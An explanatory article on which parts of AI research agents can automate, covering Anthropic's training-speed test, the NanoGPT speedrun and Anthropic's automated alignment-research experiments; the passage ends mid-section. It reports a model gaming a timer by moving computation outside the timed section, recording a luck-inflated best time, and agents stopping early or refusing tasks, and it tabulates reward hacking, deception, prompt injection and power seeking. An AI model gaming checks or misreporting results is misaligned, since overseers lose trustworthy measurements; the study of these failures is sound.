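# Which Parts of AI Research Can Be Automated and Which Resist

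## What AI research consists of and what makes a task easy to hand over

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that produces better AI systems. It includes collecting data, devising training methods, writing the code that trains a model, running that code on large clusters of processors, and testing the result. AI models now do part of this work. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, staff began by asking chatbots for snippets of code. By 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff were delegating hours of work at a time to research agents. A research agent is an AI model that plans, writes and runs code, and reads the results over many steps without a person directing each step.

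*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of automating AI research to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist who predicted in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Whether anything like that is under way depends on which parts of the research AI can take over, and the parts differ a great deal in how easy they are to hand over.

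AI R&D has two branches. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same things at lower cost. Alignment research aims to make them act as intended, and to check that they do. (Toner and colleagues use "AI R&D" for capabilities work only.) A capabilities team might ask whether a model can read a long contract at half the cost. An alignment team might ask whether a model that behaves well in tests also behaves well when nothing indicates that it is being tested. Both teams write code, train models and fix bugs, so their work differs mostly at the start and end of a project. The capabilities team can measure the cost of reading a contract directly, but there is no agreed measure of whether a model behaves as intended, so the alignment team can use a test score only as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what it wants to know. Anthropic has said that safety research usually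 needs less computing power than training a frontier model, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Some work belongs to both branches. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both more useful and easier to direct.

### One project from question to result

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. One had spent at least a month writing versions of a component called sparse attention. Ordinary attention is the part of a language model that compares each word of a text with the others, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. Sparse attention skips most of them, and the research question is whether the model can still answer as well.

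The researcher first chooses that question, then designs an experiment by deciding which model to alter, what to compare it with, which test of long-text reading to use, and how much lost accuracy the savings would justify. Someone writes the code that swaps the new component into an existing model and starts a training run so that the rest of the model can adjust. The run may occupy a cluster for days, and somebody has to watch it because machines fail and training can go wrong. Bugs turn up throughout, and those that stop the program with an error message are easier to deal with than those that let it finish and produce wrong numbers.

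Someone then has to interpret the results. If accuracy fell by three points, the cause might be the skipped comparisons, a training run that was too short or a remaining flaw in the code. The researcher has to judge which is likely before deciding what to do next, such as trying another pattern of skipping, repeating the test on a larger model or dropping the idea.

People in the field usually call the middle of this sequence engineering and its two ends research. Anthropic likewise describes engineering as writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing training, and research as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. The distinction isn't sharp, though. Toner and colleagues list interpreting unexpected results among research scientists' tasks, but a few lines later they class analyzing results as engineer-style work. Many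 people also do both jobs, whatever their title.

The steps also don't always come in order. In *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), the full account of the interviews, Owen describes the workflow as recursive. When the sparse attention code has a bug or produces an odd result, the researcher forms a hypothesis about the cause and devises a small experiment to test it. This inner loop can change the question that started the project.

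### What researchers expected in 2024

Owen, of the research group Epoch AI, sorted the interviewees' descriptions into stages and judged from their answers how hard each stage would be to automate.

| Stage | Typical work | Expectation in 2024 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Choosing a research direction | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
| Detailed planning | Experiment plans, priorities | Unclear | Researchers disagreed on how formulaic it is |
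| Prototype engineering | First working version of an idea | Easier | Code assistants were improving steadily |
| Performance engineering | Making a mature system faster or larger | Unclear | Mixed views on AI's reasoning and reliability |
| Debugging | Reproducing, locating and fixing errors | Easier | A fix is easier to verify |
| Organizing distributed training | Allocating processors, scripting jobs | Unclear | Training data leaves out many of the details |
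| Monitoring runs | Watching logs, catching failures | Easier | Often repetitive |
| Analyzing results | Deciding what an outcome means | Harder | New situations, and errors are costly |

Six of the eight stressed the importance of planning, but their accounts suggested that it takes little separate time. They spent most of their time on engineering and debugging. So when Owen asked about the next five years, all eight named engineering as the part that AI would change, and disagreed mainly about how soon. Two expected agents to carry out whole experiments from a plain-language description. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two thought the effect on research would stay modest.

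Eight interviews are a thin basis for a forecast, and most of the interviewees underestimated how fast AI would progress. By mid-2026, Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, which is close to what the two optimists had expected by 2029. The group was more accurate about the order in which abilities would arrive, since Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue.

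Two interview participants doubted that a researcher can hand over the coding and keep the thinking, which is an objection to listing separate stages at all. One argued that when nobody has done something before, researchers come to understand the results by writing the code themselves and noticing every decision it requires. If that is right, the stages of a novel project are harder to separate than they appear in the table. However, senior researchers have long handed implementation to students and junior colleagues, and Owen notes that research teams already divide high-level planning from detailed planning in this way.

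Some participants also worried about reliability. If an agent reports that a new architecture failed, a researcher may not know whether the idea failed or the agent made a mistake. All four participants who raised the subject said that somebody would have to check an unreliable agent's work, and that slow checks could use up the time saved.

### Epoch AI's taxonomy of 2026

Eight stages are too few to track automation in detail. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), by Owen's colleagues Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, provides a finer list. O\*NET is the US government's database of about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each. Its entry for computer research scientists includes tasks so broad, such as analyzing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software, that almost anything an AI engineer does would fit.

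The three wanted to correct forecasters' habit of extrapolating whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) indicates that even this kind of measurement is becoming harder. A list of tasks lets a reader ask which parts of the job a rising score covers.

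The taxonomy has six categories, whose names Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. They divide into subcategories and then into more than sixty tasks. Run, for instance, covers monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping the hardware clusters healthy, and keeping the service that answers users' requests stable. For each task the three researchers estimated how far current AI automates it:

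- 0, not used: AI adds nothing.
- 1, marginal: AI is handy now and then, for looking something up or polishing text, but the work goes on as before.
- 2, assists: AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything.
- 3, collaborates: AI does large pieces under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces.
- 4, leads: AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves.
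- 5, autonomous: AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

The levels on the scale differ mostly in who combines the parts of the task into a whole. A person still does this at level 3, but the AI does it at level 4.

The researchers split a task whenever two parts of it might plausibly be automated at very different times. They also divided tasks more finely where the work calls for research taste, meaning skill at choosing which questions, experiments and results deserve effort. One example is deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe. They decided against sorting tasks by stage of model development, partly because a task such as writing experiment code would then appear several times.

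The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, which they call quite subjective. Epoch AI published the list in a newsletter that presents its authors' views rather than the organization's. A more serious limitation is that the list describes how people do AI research today. Agents may not need to write each other memos, and future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble any current workflow. Anthropic still adopted the scale soon afterward, in September 2026, for one of its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company sorted about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records into 378 narrow categories, IT之家 reported, and judged that Claude led about 26% of its AI R&D work.

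### Five properties of a task

A rating shows how far automation has gone, but not why one task was automated before another. Any of five properties could explain the order, and they are easy to confuse.

A task is *decomposable* if it splits into parts that people or agents can do separately and then combine with little rework. A decomposable task can still be hard to check. Suppose a company wants to know how often its model deceived users last month. A hundred agents can each read a thousand conversations, and their counts can then be added up. But readers often can't tell from a transcript whether a false answer was a lie or an honest error, so the total could be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

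One participant in Owen's interviews described the opposite case, a search for a way to organize code for graphics processors that would capture most of what deep learning needs and also suit the hardware. A timer and correctness tests can grade such code quickly. But the design has to meet both demands at once, so two engineers who each took half would probably produce halves that do not fit together.

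*Clarity of specification* is how completely a request states what would count as done. Anthropic illustrates it with the tasks employees receive as they gain experience, from fixing an export button, to finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, to deciding what the team should build next quarter. A vague request can still have a result that is easy to check. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours, and the fix was easy to confirm by seeing whether the crashes recurred. Conversely, "Remove every security flaw from this program" is a clear request, but no test can show that none remain.

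*Ease of checking* is how little effort and expertise it takes to tell a good result from a bad one. *Speed and cost of feedback* are how long it takes and how much it costs to get a result to check. One of Owen's participants pointed out that some training methods fail on small models but work on very large ones. The only real test of such a method is a very large run, which can tie up a cluster for weeks, even though the final score takes only a moment to read. Feedback can also be quick but poor. Anthropic can count the lines of code its engineers merge each day, but it warns that this measures quantity over quality.

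*Predictability of the path* is how much of the route to a result a competent person could write down before starting. The participant who made the point about very large runs also imagined telling an agent to work out how to raise a model's score on some test from 75% to 80%. The goal is clear and the test can check it, but nobody can list the steps in advance. When a team retrains last month's model on newer data with the same recipe, it knows every step but waits weeks for the outcome. The steps can also be routine for people but unfamiliar to a model. Much of the work of keeping a large cluster running never appears in research papers, so models have had little chance to learn it from text.

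### Two explanations to compare

The five properties tend to occur together, and much of the debate treats them as one. Toner and colleagues rank AI R&D activities from engineering, through conducting experiments and ideation, up to strategy. Tasks near the top take longer, demand more experience, draw on more information and look harder to automate. Their term "messy" likewise covers tasks that are imprecisely specified, need a lot of context, involve other people or changing systems, or are hard to measure success on. They also report a view, common among people who expect slower progress, that the tasks automated so far are unusually easy to delineate, describe and assess. That may be true, but it doesn't establish which of these three properties made those tasks easier to automate.

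One hypothesis is that work is automated first when it is predictable and can be split into parts. On this view, agents fail because small errors accumulate over long tasks with uncertain steps, and there are fewer errors when the parts are short and separate and the steps are known. The rival hypothesis is that work is automated first when it is easy to check, because developers can train a model by trial and error on any task that a program can score, and an agent can retry a task until it passes the test.

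Simple arithmetic shows why a predictable path or a reliable test of the result could plausibly make a task easier to hand over. If any single mistake ruins a 50-step task, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it in about 36% of attempts. On a more predictable path, where the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it succeeds in about 95% of attempts without any checking. If the path stays as hard as before but the final result can be reliably tested, ten independent attempts give a 99% chance that at least one succeeds, and the test identifies it. But ten attempts at a large training run would cost ten times as much as one, and an agent that has misunderstood the problem may fail in the same way every time.

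Only tasks that are neat in some respects and messy in others can separate the two explanations. If ease of checking matters most, agents should do well on a task that is easy to score but has no obvious route to success, such as raising that test result from 75% to 80%, and badly at counting deceptive conversations. If decomposability and predictability matter most, the results should be reversed.

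The available evidence is skewed, however, because benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Benchmark results would therefore show AI succeeding mainly at checkable work even if being easy to check made no difference to success, because nobody had measured the rest.

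## Improving a fixed score: training speed and other well-specified engineering

Anthropic tests each model it releases on the same well-specified research task. The model gets a program that trains a small language model and must write the fastest version it can that still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. Anthropic sets both the goal and the measure of success.

### Anthropic's training-speed test

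The agent starts by reading the code and timing it. It then makes an edit, such as merging two operations so that the processor fetches the same data once instead of twice. It times the new version and checks that it still passes the tests. If the new version is faster and passes, the agent keeps it and makes the next edit on top of it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version and tries something else.

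The score for one attempt is the code's original running time divided by the running time of the fastest version that passed every check, so a bad edit wastes some effort but never lowers the score. Gains multiply, so ten successive edits that each cut the remaining time by a third would make the code nearly 58 times as fast.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

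Anthropic warns that these multiples depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that they are not real-world training speedups. That room can vary widely between tasks. On a second task, speeding up a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on a processor), Anthropic equates 4x with one hour of human work, 200x with eight hours and 300x with forty. The human 4x on the training task comes from Anthropic's expert reference solution, so it isn't a ceiling on what a person could do in a week.

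The exact figures have also changed. In June 2026 Anthropic found that earlier runs had used several types of processor, which affected the measured times. It repeated the test on a single type, with about 30 attempts per model.

| Model | Figure published earlier | June 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99x | 3.95x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53x | 16.45x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09x | 30.75x |
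| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.91x or 42.42x | 60.81x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77x | 50.67x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64x |
| Claude Mythos 5 | none | 69.61x |

Mythos Preview has two earlier figures because Anthropic printed 51.91x in April and listed 42.42x as the published value in June. The trend holds with either figure. Opus 4.8 scored low because it usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements and treated the result as good enough. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7, so the test partly measures how long a model keeps working.

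A timer can also give a misleading score. Anthropic reported that in some attempts, Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed section and moved the computation there, so the timer measured only a lookup. Anthropic excluded those attempts. In a separate optimization job, the same model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly on identical code. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes put the typical time at about 7.58.

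Anthropic introduced this test and similar tasks to show that a model could not yet speed up AI research much. Recent models pass almost all of them, so the test is now nearly useless for that purpose. Anthropic did not run them on Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model to a fixed score in the shortest time. The model has 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trains on eight Nvidia H100 processors until its validation loss (its error in predicting text it has not seen) falls to 3.28. Contestants may change nearly everything about the training recipe, and they have been using up the easy improvements since May 2024.

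METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, classified all 77 records set by March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The categories are subjective because METR judged how deep each idea was and where it came from, with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Most of the speedup came from methods that already existed. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6. These factors multiply to roughly the total. One record gained 30% essentially by switching to a newly released library. Shallow and moderate ideas account for a factor of about 21, and deeper ideas for about 1.5. Invention became more common as the contestants caught up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records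 used an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

Four of the 77 records name an AI agent alongside a human contributor. METR rated none of them deep. One of these agents, Station, noticed that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's, and METR found them similar to a random sample of recent human records. The official history also omits failed attempts and doesn't show how closely people directed the agents.

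In July, METR (2026) reported a more controlled comparison. It gave six models up to $10,000 each to cover both running the model and using the processors, and started them from the 78th record, a time of 85.56 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 found a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, each equal to one or two typical human contributions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve the record, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran their final versions. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that keeps the best of many measurements will keep some that were fast by chance.

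METR then estimated each model's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person would achieve the same improvement as the agent. The agent does better on smaller budgets, and the person does better on larger ones. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a 1% gain takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor. Using that figure, METR estimated horizons of about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These estimates are uncertain because the labor cost is. If a 1% gain costs $1,000 of labor, the horizon for Opus 4.8 is $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon is $14,400. But the gain of 1.5% doesn't depend on the labor estimate, and it is small for a run costing up to $10,000. Agents also beat people at low budgets and lost to them at high ones on RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven machine-learning engineering problems.

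The July result is consistent with the 52x gain. Anthropic's starting code left room for large gains, whereas contestants had already spent an estimated 1,650 hours on the speedrun before METR's agents worked on it.

### Tuning, recombination and new ideas

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes the two best agents made in METR's experiment. He would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but thought most of what the agents explored was not very novel. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants, mostly by adjusting the same few numbers. The maintainer rejected some changes as brittle, such as one that froze part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. His favorite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the processors, which it found by studying how long each training step took.

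Agents run by the company Prime Intellect did better on a different track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time. Contestants on this track may change only the optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters) and related settings. In the company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks in May. Opus 4.7 reduced the count to 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

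The winning recipe mostly combined optimizer components that people had already published, with carefully tuned settings. One component, Contra-Muon, came from a public submission that Claude read only after being restarted by the staff. The staff intervened about 100 times, often just to check on progress. Claude in particular repeatedly declared the search exhausted and waited for instructions, once for two and a half hours.

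Prime Intellect also ran a version in which every idea had to pass a novelty check, so that agents could not just recombine ideas from the leaderboard, the papers and their own earlier work. Neither agent improved on the baseline in this version.

That failure bears on whether ease of checking or predictability matters more. The score was as easy to check as before, and the agents could retry as often as their computing time allowed. But they could no longer follow work others had already done, and their progress stopped, so a reliable score was evidently not enough. The experiment is small, though, and the rule was severe, since human contestants also build on one another's work all the time. Human invention is slow too. METR estimates that an original change takes roughly eight times as much effort per 1% of speedup as an imported one.

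A bigger trial followed in August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, in which 18 models attempted the same track in 153 runs without internet access. They started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, while the human record had by then fallen to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 81.7% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%, and GPT-5.5 only 8.1%. In May, GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 steps with access to other people's submissions. The two setups differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but GPT-5.5's weaker result in August suggests how much that access had helped.

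None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models hit on similar ideas. The strong models stood out for their skill in running experiments, which went beyond tuning. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single unlucky run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that worsened results separately but improved them together. Opus 5 retuned a setting because the rest of the recipe had changed since it was last tuned, and set a new record.

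Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so these figures show what a model can do on a good run. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day. Results were much lower in a benchmark by the company Intology, which Prime Intellect cites. Agents there had about 2.7 days, again without internet access, and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress on the speedrun.

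Newer models are still getting better at this kind of work. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR tested it on a restricted version of the speedrun and, according to Anthropic, found it markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the model on similar tasks. Such training would explain part of the result, but the improvement would still be real.

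### Other tasks with a score

Several benchmarks apply the same approach to other engineering work. In *1GC-7RC*, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents 40 to 120 minutes to improve models for tasks such as classifying images, labeling molecules and forecasting electricity data. Performance varied widely, and some runs failed because the agent broke the rules or refused to do the task.

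Two other benchmarks come closer to the work of an AI laboratory. In PostTrainBench, agents have a fixed time to put a small language model through post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behavior, and the model is then scored on question answering. In MLS-Bench, agents must improve the method itself, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents' results are compared with those of experts, and the agents can edit only a narrow part of the code. That restriction should make it harder to score well by adjusting settings elsewhere, which is how agents made much of their progress on the speedrun.

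MirrorCode covers a different kind of engineering, rebuilding software from a full specification. Anthropic has long used a similar task, in which a model must write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) for an unfamiliar programming language. The model gets the language's specification and a set of test cases. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 69% of the complex tests and Mythos 5 passed 85%, short of the 90% that Anthropic equates with forty hours of human work. This was the only task in the suite on which Mythos 5 missed the human threshold.

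Both the specification and the tests are almost as clear as possible, so neither explains the shortfall. One plausible reason is that the parts of a compiler depend on one another. An agent speeding up training code can skip an optimization it can't get to work and still score high, whereas a compiler that mishandles one language feature will fail every test that uses it.

### Whether small-scale gains survive at large scale

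A common objection to all these results is that improvements found on tiny models may be worthless on large ones. Frontier models are far larger than the speedrun's 124-million-parameter model and often have different architectures. A setting tuned for a 90-second run may be wrong for a run of several months, and a trick that exploits the exact finishing line is useless in a run without one. The speedrun's maintainer expected the agents' adjustments to be less useful on other models. Prime Intellect also has no strong conviction that methods from this kind of contest would scale.

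A small contest can still produce methods that matter for frontier models. METR notes that Muon, an optimizer that a contestant invented for the third speedrun record, was later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But a human invented Muon, and METR classed it as a breakthrough, a category that none of the agents' records reached.

Small tests can also miss good ideas, as one of Owen's interviewees pointed out. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that efficiency gains from new algorithms grow as developers use more computing power. An agent that keeps only what helps a small model would discard a method that helps only at larger scale.

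Testing on a large model would be the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. METR points out that measuring a new pretraining method at frontier scale can take millions of dollars of computing. A laboratory can't afford to edit, run and measure hundreds of times at that price. Work on post-training, or on running a finished model more cheaply, is often much cheaper to test. OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

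Some engineering avoids the problem of scale because the agent can work on the production code itself. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up a kernel used in training the Gemini models by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by about 1%. It also reported that the system had found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. The kernel gain held at full scale, but the kernel accounts for only a small part of a training run.

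## Alignment problems with a score: Anthropic's automated researchers

Most alignment questions have no measure comparable to the timer that can grade training code. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellows program looked for exceptions, and in April and August 2026 they reported two experiments on alignment problems that a program can score. Teams of Claude agents worked on these problems much as agents work on the speedrun.

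### Weak teachers and strong students

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, or training a capable model with guidance from a less capable one. This stands in for a problem that developers may face later. They now train models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers, and those judgments will become less reliable if models produce work that people can't follow, such as millions of lines of complicated code.

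In the experimental version, a weak model stands in for the human supervisor. It labels a set of examples, some of them incorrectly, and a strong model trains on those labels. The strong model may copy the weak model's mistakes. But it may also use the labels as a rough guide to the task, draw on what it has already learned, and end up better than the weak model.

EleutherAI, a research group, describes the usual way of measuring this, which comes from earlier work by Burns and colleagues. It needs three scores on the same test. The weak baseline is the teacher's own score. The result is the strong model's score after it has trained on the teacher's labels. The ceiling is the score of another copy of the strong model, one that trained on the correct labels. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is then:

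PGR = (result − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test right and the strong model gets 80% right after training on correct labels. If the strong model gets 65% right after training on the teacher's labels, its PGR is (65 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.25. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model only matches its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that the teacher's errors did no harm. The PGR is negative if the strong model does worse than its teacher.

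### Nine agents and a scoring server

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The gap between the two was large, yet each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23, which would mean the student in the example above gets 64.6% right.

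The team then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an isolated workspace, ready-made code for training and running models, and the methods the two people had tuned. The agents shared a forum for findings and a store for code. They had no access to the correct labels, so they could test a method only by sending its predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. They could do this any number of times.

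Each agent also received a different short, deliberately vague starting prompt and decided everything after that itself. One prompt suggested interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another suggested giving some training examples more weight than others. A third, as Clark reports in *Import AI 454*, suggested combining weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, a way of drawing out what a model knows without giving it labels.

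The best method reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, after 800 agent-hours in total. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

However, the people tuned four known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Working eight hours a day for seven days, the two people would also have put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The result therefore shows that $18,000 worth of agents can get much further than a week of expert tuning, but it doesn't establish that an agent gets more done per hour than a researcher.

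### What the agents found

Most of the methods were simple. One scored 0.68 by training first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, and then on all of them at a lower learning rate. Another, which scored 0.78, estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, partly by comparing it with the strong model's own prediction before any training, and used these estimates to correct the labels. A third, which scored 0.75 and which Wen and colleagues called alien, kept only the examples whose labels fitted the similarities between examples in the strong model's internal representations.

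The researchers had expected many of these directions to fail. If experts couldn't predict which approaches would work, the result favors the view that having a quick and reliable score matters more than knowing which approach to take. However, the agents started from published methods, and nobody had spent long on this particular pair of models.

The vague starting prompts helped a lot. When the team ran nine agents without them, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, mostly versions of self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that these agents still reached almost three times the human score but fell well short of 0.97. More detailed guidance made results worse. In early trials, agents that had to follow a fixed workflow rushed into full training runs before testing whether an idea's basic assumption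 held, so they did worse than agents with no workflow. Giving agents a long list of specific ideas written in advance by Claude also led to worse results.

### From chat to math, code and a production model

The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test set in effect became a practice set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. A score of 0.97 therefore overstates how well the method would do on fresh questions. A better test is to try the method on a task that played no part in the search.

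The researchers applied two of the best methods to two new tasks, judging whether answers to math problems were right and whether code was right. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, about double the human result on code. The other scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse than its teacher on code. That method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code than for math.

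The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and a dataset of preferences between chat replies. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting one, which had scored 0.78 on the original task. That method works only if the strong model leans clearly toward one reply before training, and its leanings on the production data were too weak. The researchers suspect they measured those leanings too crudely, because they only asked the model to choose between A and B without reasoning first. Nobody has shown whether the 0.97 method works on a production model.

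### What people still did

Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, says choosing research directions was the only meaningful role people had in this research, but that leaves out most of the preparation. The researchers chose the problem because it has a single objective measure, which Anthropic admits makes it unusually well suited to automation. They picked two models far enough apart to leave a gap worth closing. They built three datasets and checked them for accidental clues, for example by making sure that right and wrong programs were equally common at every level of difficulty. They also adapted the measure, set up the server that calculated it, and decided afterward which tests would count as evidence that a method worked elsewhere.

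People also had to understand the results. Wen and colleagues report that this took far less time than inventing the methods would have, but they expect it to get harder if agents optimize for the score alone.

### Ten alignment failures

The August experiment was closer to everyday alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) listed ten kinds of bad behavior for which other researchers had already built public benchmarks. For each one, they asked agents to retrain a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that did badly on the benchmarks.

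Deception is a typical case. A small model may correctly answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra, then give a different answer when a user offers a $200 tip for one they would prefer. The benchmark first establishes what the model believes, then tests whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure.

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Four other agents first surveyed the literature. Each of the five then went through the same loop:

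1. It read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, and chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any result, so that it could not invent a justification afterward.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected anything that broke the rules. An agent could not train on benchmark questions, and it could not copy good behavior from itself or any other stronger model.
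4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scored the retrained model and posted the result for the other agents to see.

The score has the same form as PGR. For each benchmark, it is the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the new method closes. The agents saw three to five benchmarks per failure, and the program combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric mean is 32%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, the combined score is zero.

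| Failure | Behavior the benchmarks penalize | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in a document or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
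| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
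| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had at least a year's experience and had written a paper on at least one of the ten. They had up to eight hours per idea. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

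The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. Claude cost about $4 an hour per agent, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

But the people never saw a score and could not revise the one written proposal they submitted. The agents' figure, by contrast, is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The geometric mean widens this difference, because a proposal that misses one benchmark gets zero, and only someone who sees the scores can find and fix the weakness. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that kept the model's general abilities intact scored above zero.

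The figures for deception also need care. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, and that the human researchers closed 20%, averaged over all their proposals for this failure. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%. That proposal and the agents' best method shared a central idea, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it. Chen and colleagues see these results as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them, rather than as a direct comparison.

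Giving agents a human idea to start from did not help either. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's proposal scored similarly to 30 that did not. Different starting prompts had helped a lot in April, but those prompts were vague, while the August ones were complete proposals. Groups of agents that started from five different human ideas explored more widely at first, but lost that advantage after about 20 methods.

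Most of the agents' methods came from the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique based on earlier published work. When Prime Intellect forbade agents on the speedrun from reusing known ideas, their progress stopped. Chen and colleagues imposed a similar restriction for two failures, approving a method only if a judging model found it surprising enough, but their agents kept improving. They beat the unrestricted run on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking. One plausible reason is that a small model with alignment failures leaves much more room for improvement than a training recipe that contestants have refined for two years. The judge's standard may also have been easier to meet than Prime Intellect's.

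### Whether the improvements carried over

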